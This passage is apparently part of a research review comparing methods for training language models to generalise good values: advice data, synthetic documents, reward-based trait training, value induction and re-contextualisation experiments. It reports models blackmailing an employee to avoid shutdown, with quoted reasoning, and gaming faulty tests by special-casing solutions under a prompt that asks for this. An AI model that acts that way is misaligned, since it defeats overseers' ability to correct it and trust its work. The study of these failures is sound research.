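Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset they call difficult advice. Here the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. The assistant only has to give advice. The pipeline has six steps:

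1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Generate a response, with an instruction in the system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
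6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it as closely as possible.

Anthropic used Sonnet 4 for the drafting because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment.

In one conversation, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise a limit on automated defences. The defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a figure because it doesn't know enough about the grid and because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should decide. It suggests letting the system take easily reversible measures immediately, looks for ways to speed up approval, and asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The tenant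 with the forged reference needs a similar response, one that explains its limit and offers practical help.

The table gives the average misalignment rate on the three honeypot evaluations.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, no added instructions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts, best added instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
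| Honeypot transcripts, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, about 28 times as much data. The advice data also resembles the test much less, because the model uses no tools and has nothing at stake itself.

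The advice data resembled the blackmail scenario more in the norm at stake than in the setting. In the more detailed description of the pipeline, Claude starts from a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and then derives relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid conversation and the blackmail scenario both concern whether people keep control of an automated system, so the dataset tests whether a model can recognise a familiar issue in an unfamiliar setting. Liu and colleagues found that their older models mostly generalised by surface similarity, so the success of the advice data is encouraging.

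The ablations make it harder to tell what role the reasons played. Skipping the review of the prompts raised the rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to Sonnet 4's starting rate. But the model that wrote the responses before the rewrite had already been told to follow the constitution, and a thoughtful reply to someone with an ethical problem almost always gives some reasons. If those responses did give reasons, then giving reasons was not enough, and the rewrite must have replaced weak reasons with better ones or changed something else.

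### Results beyond the honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for a wider range of misbehaviour. They compared the original Sonnet 4, models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot datasets, and the model trained on difficult advice. The advice model scored best overall on misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these broader measures, despite its large effect on the honeypot tests.

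This is the strongest evidence in the study that the norm transferred, but it also complicates the claim that the reasons caused the transfer. The larger honeypot dataset was made with the method that added instructions about values, so its transcripts also explained their ethics, yet the benefit was still mostly limited to scenarios similar to those in training. The advice data had other advantages, such as more varied situations and a final rewrite against the constitution.

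Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. Anthropic reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward have never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. This result is less meaningful for Haiku 4.5 itself, because Anthropic also trained that model on the honeypots.

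The published scenarios may no longer be a good test of any developer's models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four newer models from three developers, and concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a model trained only to be helpful became safer after fine-tuning on examples that followed a constitution, even on categories of harm left out of the training data. But the ranking of the ethical perspectives written into the constitutions could change as the tests became less familiar, so a developer who chose the rationales that scored best on familiar cases might choose the wrong ones for unfamiliar cases.

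### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their data does not separate the two. The judge checked only that the assistant had not done what the scenario tempted it to do, so the instructions could still change its actions in other ways. The combined instructions told it to object openly and leave the decision to people, which is a better action as well as a better explanation, and the published excerpt shows it planning to do so.

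According to Anthropic's fuller account, the responses behind the 3% result were new ones, sampled under different instructions, so their tone, care and plan could all have changed along with the reasons. Anthropic's shorter account says that the responses were rewritten to include deliberation about values, which sounds as though the researchers only added reasons. The final rewrite of the advice data could also have changed more than the reasons, including the advice itself.

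Unplanned differences between training texts can affect misbehaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Gemini and Claude each generated examples of tool use from the same harmless instructions and tasks. A model trained on Gemini's examples leaked information in 15.5% of tests, compared with 11.0% after training on Claude's and 4.6% for the baseline. Both trained models' blackmail rates stayed near zero. The gap between the Gemini and Claude results is much smaller than the drop from 15% to 3% in Anthropic's experiment, so unplanned differences in style could explain some of that drop but probably not all of it.

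*Conditional misalignment* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, though in private traces and for a different problem. It concerns inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that accounts for bad behaviour to the training prompts, hoping that the model will not show the behaviour without it. The behaviour can return when the instruction appears after deployment. The experiment trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses that Qwen3-32B had written with reasoning traces, either keeping the traces or removing them. When the instruction reappeared, misalignment was 3.1% with the traces and 6.3% without them. Training on responses written without reasoning gave 18.4%.

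The traces helped, but about four-fifths of the improvement came without any reasoning in the training text. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that the empty tags left where the traces had been may have had some effect. It may also be that a model writes better answers after reasoning, and the student learned from those answers. In Anthropic's data too, a teacher told to think about ethics may behave better, and its student may copy the behaviour while the explanation adds little.

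To find out, researchers could take a set of honeypot scenarios, fix the assistant's tool calls and final message, and add one of several passages by the same writer, matched in length and tone. For the fishing-boat scenario, an ethical passage would say that sabotage deceives the people relying on the comparison. A prudential passage would say that the sabotage would be discovered through the system logs. A third passage would carefully review the state of the repairs without giving a reason, and a fourth would give an ethical reason from a different scenario. A fifth group would get no passage.

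If the ethical content causes the improvement, the first group should do best on new scenarios, with the clearest advantage in those where nobody could ever discover the misconduct. A model that had learned only the prudential reason should misbehave in those scenarios. If all four passages help equally, the cause is more likely to be the careful tone or the extra text before the action. Repeating the experiment with the passages moved into a private trace would test whether their position matters. The advice data needs its own control, in which Claude rewrites every response for clarity and thoroughness without seeing the constitution.

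### The blackmail scenario before and after training

Kutasov and colleagues publish extracts of the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario, where its assigned goal is to serve American interests. In a typical extract from before the extra training, the model writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and calls the matter an ethical grey area. It then argues that being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal, and that the stakes are high.

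After training on difficult advice, the model works through five options. It rejects blackmail as manipulative, and rejects telling the leadership about the affair because the affair is irrelevant to the decision. It considers complaining about the rushed timetable, but notes that the chief executive approved the shutdown. It decides to comply. It also now interprets its goal as serving American interests by legitimate means, so the goal no longer gives it a reason to resist.

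The second extract is a far better moral argument than the first, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A model trained on thoughtful explanations should produce them whether or not they drive its choices, so the argument could be post-hoc rationalisation.

The extract also gives too many reasons for us to tell which of them mattered, because privacy, the wrongness of threats, the legitimacy of the shutdown and the example set for other AIs all support the same choice. Changing the facts would help separate them. If the employee were acting without authority, a model that cared about legitimate process should report him to the leadership, but still not threaten him. Experimenters could also insert the old argument about high stakes partway through the new model's reasoning and see whether it returned to blackmail.

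There are also general reasons for caution. Pavel Izmailov, who works with Anthropic's reasoning team, is quoted in NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* as saying the chances that the usual training of reasoning models encourages faithful traces are "not very high". Models may also be doing less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

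### Anthropic's later doubts about generalisation

Jack Lindsey's judgement in the same update, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, is much less hopeful than that of *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is an assessment in a statement of priorities, not an experimental result, and the word "often" allows exceptions. It agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found for honeypot training. It is harder to reconcile with the success of their advice data, but that success was measured on one line of models, with three honeypots and an older version of the broader assessment. By December, Anthropic also had months of experience with models trained with these methods, so its later judgement deserves some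 weight.

New failures continue to appear in other settings. In July 2026 Anthropic described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI, and coaching whistleblowers. Training on a different kind of data, documents about well-behaved AIs, has also had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports little effect on realistic tests.

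In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known alignment problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure, then looked for the same failures in new settings. Shaping a model's character is supposed to prevent failures that nobody has thought to measure, which is much harder to achieve or check. The difficult-advice experiment falls between the two, since its designers had one failure in mind but saw improvement on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods will work as models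 become more capable, and that other developers may get different results.

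## Teaching values without reasoning traces: documents, stories and rewards

Developers can teach a model values by training it on documents and stories about how an AI should behave, instead of on conversations. They can also train it by scoring its own answers, without showing it a good one. Neither method requires anyone to write reasoning traces, so both help test whether models need them.

In the tenant example, a document might be a news story about an AI that declined to sign for the absent manager and told a reporter why. In training with rewards, the model would write its own replies to the tenant, and a grader would give higher scores to those that offered honest help.

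### Documents about Claude and stories about other AIs

Anthropic's method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues start with a base model, which predicts text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. They train it on AI-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, then on a small set of general conversations so it can chat. They aim to change the expectations about AIs that the model picked up from fiction.

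To produce one set of documents, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It split these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and drafted documents of each subtype with the constitution in its prompt. A fresh copy of Claude revised every draft, and a final scoring step removed documents that fitted the constitution poorly. The instructions allowed documents that criticise the constitution, but not ones that show Claude violating it.

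The stories narrate an AI character's decisions. Many show the character setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. They often include an inner monologue that gives value rationales, but the model learns these rationales as part of a narrative and isn't trained to write them before its own answers.

Training on a large mixture of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The blackmail rate was still falling when the mixture reached 350 million tokens.

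Training on the difficult-advice dataset produced a lower rate with far less text, but the two results aren't directly comparable. That experiment used a model that had already been through Anthropic's safety training, while the document experiments started from base models.

Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories helps. They suspect that the emphasis on psychological health matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well. Comparing these stories with versions that keep the same events but omit the inner monologue would show whether the narrated reasons help.

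### Knowing the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also converted documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. For every style of document they tried, models learned the constitution better from the original documents than from the chats, as measured by tests of factual recall and hallucination. Their explanation is that models learn facts mostly from documents and learn how to use those facts from chats. A model trained on the chats might learn only that the assistant tends to make up answers to such questions.

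The documents were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The chats also recited information about values rather than applying them to a problem, as the difficult-advice conversations do. So the comparison doesn't show that documents are better than demonstrations of good behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* suggests that training on documents and training on conversations have different strengths. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits it wanted, on conversations that showed those traits, or on both. Documents were much better than conversations at teaching the model to list the traits, but the early document-trained models did not reliably act on them. Conversations improved results on all four out-of-distribution safety tests, one of which had the model act as therapist to a simulated client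 with delusions. Documents improved most of these results, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which severely damaged the model's general abilities.

Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. The models that recalled it better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve all three scores even if recall didn't cause the good behaviour.

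After document training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully taken on the Claude character. The difference remained after training on high-quality conversations and was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn Claude's values as facts about someone else. Reasoning traces might work better here because they present the reasons as the model's own, but these experiments did not include them.

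To find out whether the benefits last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, and then one trained on the same general data, one on conversations focused on harmlessness, and one on conversations about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that the versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned. The test was fairly gentle because the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behaviour. Training that rewards only correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems would be a harder test.

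### OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining

In March 2026, OpenAI ran a test of that kind on alignment midtraining. This stage trains a model on documents about AI behaviour, after general pretraining and before the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) produced the documents for *Alignment Pretraining*. They wrote test questions that each offer an AI an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of these questions, they then generated thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AIs choose well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and both sets explain why the AI avoided the alternative.

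Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When documents about good choices made up about 1% of the training text, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% on questions for which they had generated documents, and from 40% to 6% on other questions. Documents about bad choices raised the share from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and left it at 40% on the second. After ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation, both the model trained on documents about good choices and the model without added documents were tested with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first gave misaligned answers 9% of the time and the second 34%. But the models only had to pick one of two options, and Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

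OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good choices, another on the same number about bad choices, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. In its summary, OpenAI says the harm from documents about bad choices tended to disappear with reasoning training.

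On tests less like the training documents, the models did not rank in the expected order. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, one of which used real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to elicit deception. On five of the seven, the model trained on good choices and the model trained on bad choices scored similarly. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad choices did better. Both models did at least as well as the one without added documents on every chat test. On tests of agents, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

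These results count against the idea that the documents work by teaching good values and the reasons for them. If a story about a deceptive AI helps as much as a story about an honest one, the benefit probably comes from something the stories share. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment more salient to the model, which may then learn good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning.

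### Why the two laboratories disagree

The table compares OpenAI's experiment with Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of the constitution and Claude's character, with stories about well-behaved AIs | Scenarios in which fictional AIs choose well or badly |
| Amount | Up to 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Model | Base models of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 class | A model about the size of o4-mini |
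| Later training | General conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness in one experiment | Supervised and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
| Comparison models | No documents | No documents, or documents about bad choices |
| Main tests | Honeypots, questions about values, an automated alignment assessment | Scenario questions, seven chat tests, agentic tests |

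The amount of text is unlikely to explain the disagreement. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw large effects with similar amounts.

The later training is a more likely cause. Anthropic's general conversations came from its production training and included a little harmlessness data, so they may have encouraged the model to act as the character in the documents. OpenAI's model spent its later training solving problems that had little to do with that character. Its chat scores also improved during reinforcement learning on every test except blackmail, so the documents had less room to improve them further.

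The documents also differ. Anthropic's documents describe a named character with a wide range of values, and Anthropic then trains a model to be that character. One of OpenAI's documents is a story about an AI monitor called Astra, and nothing in the later training taught the model that it was like Astra. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also reduced misalignment with a small set of stories about AIs that weren't Claude.

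Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. Both laboratories used a version of the blackmail scenario, and their results on it agree. OpenAI's model trained on good choices did better than the one trained on bad choices, and Anthropic's models with added documents did substantially better than the one without. This kind of training may reduce blackmail more than it reduces other misbehaviour. However, Anthropic's evidence isn't limited to blackmail, since it also reports gains on a light version of its automated assessment.

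The most useful experiment would be for Anthropic to add OpenAI's control by training on documents about a Claude that violates its constitution. If this also reduced blackmail, the reduction probably would not depend on the constitution's content. If it increased blackmail, OpenAI's result would look specific to its documents or its later training.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Three months after its negative result, OpenAI published a much more positive one, from a method that used no documents about values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks. A language model generated difficult conversations for each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good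 response.

In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, the assistant should clearly retract the claim, invent no new citations, distinguish the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims that the user can check.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model used the same amount of computing power on standard data alone. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

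The gains also extended to other domains. When the added conversations concerned only health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. These coding tasks are very different from giving advice about turmeric, but both test whether a model will admit that it can't deliver what someone wants.

The conversations alone didn't produce the effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

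More frequent refusals explain only some of the gains. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. On prompts where neither model refused, the model trained on beneficial traits still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

### Whether the reward covered the reasoning

The criteria describe what a good response should do. The paper doesn't say whether the grader also had access to the reasoning trace. Any scoring of the trace was probably unintentional, because OpenAI treats this as a mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a system OpenAI built to detect such scoring automatically.

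Even when reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, it also makes the trace before that answer more likely, so the model could have developed better moral reasoning without anyone writing it an example. Jagadeesh and colleagues had another model try to detect misbehaviour from the trained model's traces, and it did no worse than with the comparison model's traces. On a test of scheming, the monitoring score rose from 0.740 to 0.907, where 1 is perfect. This is mildly reassuring about the traces, but a trace can reveal misbehaviour without giving the real reasons for good behaviour.

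The experiment is strong evidence against the view that developers must write out reasons for a model before good behaviour will generalise. OpenAI had argued for deliberative alignment partly on the grounds that training on labels doesn't teach a model the principles behind them. In this experiment, the behaviour transferred from health conversations to code, although Jagadeesh and colleagues used the criteria to determine scores, gave the model no example answers to imitate, and did no document training on the traits beforehand.

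A smaller result from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more varied system prompts to their harmlessness training but left the users' requests unchanged. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster, although neither change gave the model any new reasons.

But the OpenAI experiment doesn't show that reasons are useless. One rewarded trait was making assumptions and uncertainty visible to the user, so good answers often had to include explanations. In a published example, the trained model warns a user that stopping a benzodiazepine suddenly can cause seizures, while the comparison model just recommends films. Pretraining had also exposed the model to many arguments about honesty and harm, and the reward may have taught it to apply them. The study didn't train a model on written reasons for comparison, so it can't show which method works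 better or whether combining them would help.

### Side effects of training a value

Rewarding a value can also change behaviour the developer did not intend to change. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied this with preference data in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They used a language model to find pairs of responses in which only one expressed a given value, such as empathy, privacy or humour. They labelled that response as the better one, even if the original dataset preferred the other.

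They created a dataset for each of 15 values and trained eight open models on each using direct preference optimisation. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the standard form of this method minimises

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p is the model under training, p₀ is the model before training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss doesn't include the reason one response is better, so the model can learn any feature that the preferred responses tend to share.

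Training a model for one value also led it to express others. Models trained for creativity expressed innovation, and those trained for justice expressed fairness. Models trained for empathy, honesty or privacy refused more harmful requests, while models trained for creativity refused fewer, with a larger drop than models trained for violence or deception.

Training for any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic in tone and more validating of the user. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models became more sycophantic, though their test measured validation and other humanlike behaviour rather than whether the models agreed with false claims. Training also had stranger side effects, such as making a model trained for humour more likely to claim that it had a physical body.

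It is unclear how much of this came from training. The tests of side effects compared models that had both the training and a system prompt telling them to express the value against models that had neither. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, training alone raised the share of responses expressing the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the prompt alone raised it to 42.9%. The prompt could therefore have caused most of the extra validation too.

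Google DeepMind saw a clearer side effect when it taught a model "appropriate agency" using examples that ask for clarification when a request is vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool to find overused patterns in a dataset, and found that many of its examples also began by validating the user's feelings. Removing those examples reduced the share of the model's responses that opened this way from 26% to 20%, but did not make the model less likely to confirm a user's delusions.

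Training on values doesn't always make a model validate users more. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model improved on a test of sycophancy, perhaps because their criteria rewarded telling users things they did not want to hear. Written reasons might also help by showing where a value stops applying. The description of traits that worked best for Google DeepMind explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but the team did not test whether those explanations were why it worked best.

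## Training on undesirable reasons and norms

If good reasons in the training text help a model behave well, bad reasons might do harm even when every decision in the text is right. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tested this on programming problems. They prompted a model to cheat, removed every solution that cheated, and trained on the remaining honest solutions. The model cheated more after training than before.

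### Honest solutions written under a prompt to cheat

Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, a program needs a special case that returns the wrong number for those inputs, which is a form of reward hacking.

The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes traces and solutions with a system prompt that tells it to pass the tests, even if it has to special-case its solution, or it won't be rewarded.
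2. The researchers remove every solution that games a test.
3. They delete the system prompt and fine-tune on what remains.

They called this re-contextualisation because the model trains on text under a different prompt from the one that produced it. It is context distillation with a filter, much like Anthropic's method for its honeypot transcripts, except that the deleted instructions encouraged bad behaviour instead of good.

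With the prompt in place, GPT-4o-mini gamed the tests in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept one honest solution at random. A problem needed only one honest solution out of ten to be included, so the data retained many of the problems the model was more likely to game. The final set had only 146 examples. The control, called standard training, used honest solutions but kept the system prompt. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

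Standard training on honest solutions made GPT-4o-mini game the tests less often, as one would expect. Training with the prompt deleted made it game them significantly more often than before any training.

The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the solutions from GPT-4o-mini. With the prompt deleted, gaming rose for GPT-4o but fell for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had started at high rates. All of them still gamed the tests more than they did after standard training.

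Training on honest solutions with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much gaming as standard training on solutions that all gamed the tests. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the standard training data still contained the prompt asking for gaming, so the model could learn to game the tests only when told to. When the researchers deleted the prompt from the gaming solutions too, they got the highest rate of all.

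### Why thinking about cheating might lead to cheating

The researchers' preferred explanation is that training reinforced lines of thought as well as answers. They had a language model check the traces in the final training set. It found that 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognised that one of them was wrong.

In the trace for the minimum problem, the model notices the wrong test and considers a conditional structure to work around it, but decides to implement the correct logic first, and its program is correct. In another example, the model reasons that it may have to return the first of three numbers even when another is larger, but then writes a program that correctly returns the largest. These are among the more suspicious cases. Of ten randomly chosen examples, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

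In the tenant example, a similar trace would include reasoning about how to make the former manager's signature look convincing, and the model would still decline to sign in its reply.

It may seem odd that such examples could encourage cheating, since the suspicious thoughts in them always lead to honest answers. But the loss covers the trace as well as the answer. Let q be the share of traces in which the model considers gaming the tests, g₁ the rate at which it games them after such a trace, and g₀ the rate after any other trace. Then

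P(gaming) = q × g₁ + (1 − q) × g₀

Training on these examples should lower g₁, because the answers are honest, but it may raise q. Suppose q starts at 10%, g₁ at 60% and g₀ at 2%, which gives a gaming rate of 7.8%. If training raises q to 40% and lowers g₁ to 40% and g₀ to 1%, the gaming rate more than doubles to 16.6%, even though the model games less often after either kind of trace.

These numbers are invented, but the formula also fits the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. A model that often games the tests probably also considers gaming them often. That leaves little room for q to rise, so the honest answers have the larger effect. If this is right, much longer training on the same kind of data might reduce gaming in GPT-4o-mini too.

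The explanation requires answers to depend to some extent on traces. If training had taught only a style of reasoning (the first of the three possible lessons of trace training), a higher q would not have changed the solutions. On this reading, the result is evidence that reasons influence actions, in this case for the worse. But the analysis covers only the traces in the training data, not what the trained models wrote when tested. Measuring q, g₁ and g₀ before and after training would test the explanation fairly directly.

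### Leftover cheating

A simpler explanation is that the filter missed some solutions that gamed the tests, and it may not take many. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only 1.2% of about 15,600 fine-tuning examples showed reward hacking (the equivalent of fewer than two in a set of 146), but they strongly influenced how models behaved in later reinforcement learning.

*Conditional misalignment* gives another reason to worry about small amounts of undesirable data left in a training set. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still showed misalignment when the test prompts resembled the coding examples. In the perfect-labels experiment, the training and test problems were of the same kind, so the test problems would have contained the cues for any leftover behaviour.

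The filter, which used a language model as judge, did miss some special-cased solutions. The researchers found two or three by reading many of the examples and searching for suspicious words, and removed them. They had also seen the effect in an earlier multiple-choice version, where the model reasons and then picks one of two programs, only one of which games the tests. That version needs no judge, because the choice shows whether the model cheated. The later reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code* could reward gaming, whereas nothing in this experiment did. Leftover solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

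### Hidden traits and transfer between models

The third explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher, for example, that it loves cats, and the teacher writes lists of numbers. Experimenters discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list, then train the student on the rest without the system prompt. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal more often.

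The perfect-labels experiment has the same structure, in that it prompts a teacher model, filters the outputs and deletes the prompt. Perhaps honest programs carry a similar statistical signature when the model that wrote them was told to pass the tests at any cost. If so, the content of the traces might not matter.

The researchers tried other models because early work suggested that subliminal learning may work only when teacher and student start from the same initial weights. If the effect were purely subliminal, data from GPT-4o-mini should not have affected a different base model. It did, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal.

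More recent evidence on that assumption is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions. No preference rose more than 1.3 percentage points above the untrained student's rate, and four of the six fell below it. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences can pass between small models with different initial weights, pretraining data and architectures.

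The transfer was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the corresponding figures were 14% and 2.5 points. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, so the signal can be very simple and still go unnoticed by someone reading the data.

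Transfer to GPT-4o is therefore evidence against a purely subliminal effect, but it doesn't rule one out. OpenAI's models may also share more of their training than Pythia and OLMo do. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, and the researchers suggest subliminal learning may have added to the effect in that model. Alternatively, a model may learn more easily from text similar to its own, as *Shape of Thought* proposed for mathematics.

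### The missing answer-only control

The most useful missing experiment is to train on the same 146 programs without the traces. If gaming still rose, the cause would have to be in the programs themselves, either as a hidden trait or as leftover cheating. If it didn't, the traces would be the more likely cause. The researchers agreed that this test and one with rewritten traces would be valuable.

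Standard training, which keeps the prompt, can't replace training with the prompt removed. The prompt already accounts for some of what the programs and traces contain, so keeping it would weaken the effect under all three explanations.

Even a clear result from answer-only training would leave some doubt about how the traces work, because they could carry a hidden trait of their own. Researchers could test this by removing only the passages about passing the tests and, separately, by rewording the traces while keeping the meaning of those passages. If the reinforced thoughts cause the effect, the first change should remove most of it and the second should leave it intact.

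Until then, the experiment shows that correct final answers don't make training data safe, but it doesn't show that the written reasons caused the harm. It is also a small result from one kind of programming task, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models game tests. The result alone also doesn't justify penalising suspicious thoughts in traces, because doing so can teach a model to leave them out.

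### Reversing the prompts

The same mechanism can also reduce gaming instead of increasing it, if the contrast between the prompts is reversed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes a later form of recontextualisation that does this. The model writes its answers with a prompt that warns against misbehaviour, then trains on them with a prompt that allows it.

The difference in loss may explain this. Suppose a model states an intention to pass the tests in 30% of its traces with a prompt that asks for this, and in 5% without one. If we treat the statement as a single event, its loss is −log 0.30, or about 1.2, with the prompt and −log 0.05, or about 3.0, without it. Deleting the prompt raises the loss, so training on the statement changes the model more. Adding a prompt that permits gaming has the opposite effect, because it raises the probability the model assigns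 to any interest in the tests that remains in the text.

Inoculation prompting relies on a similar contrast but leaves the bad answers in the data. For example, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to write code that works only on the given test case.

Africa and Holmes fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on programs with hard-coded answers, and it then hard-coded answers to 96.3% of new problems. The rate was 4.9% when they added an inoculation prompt and some clean examples to the training data, though the clean examples may account for part of that drop.

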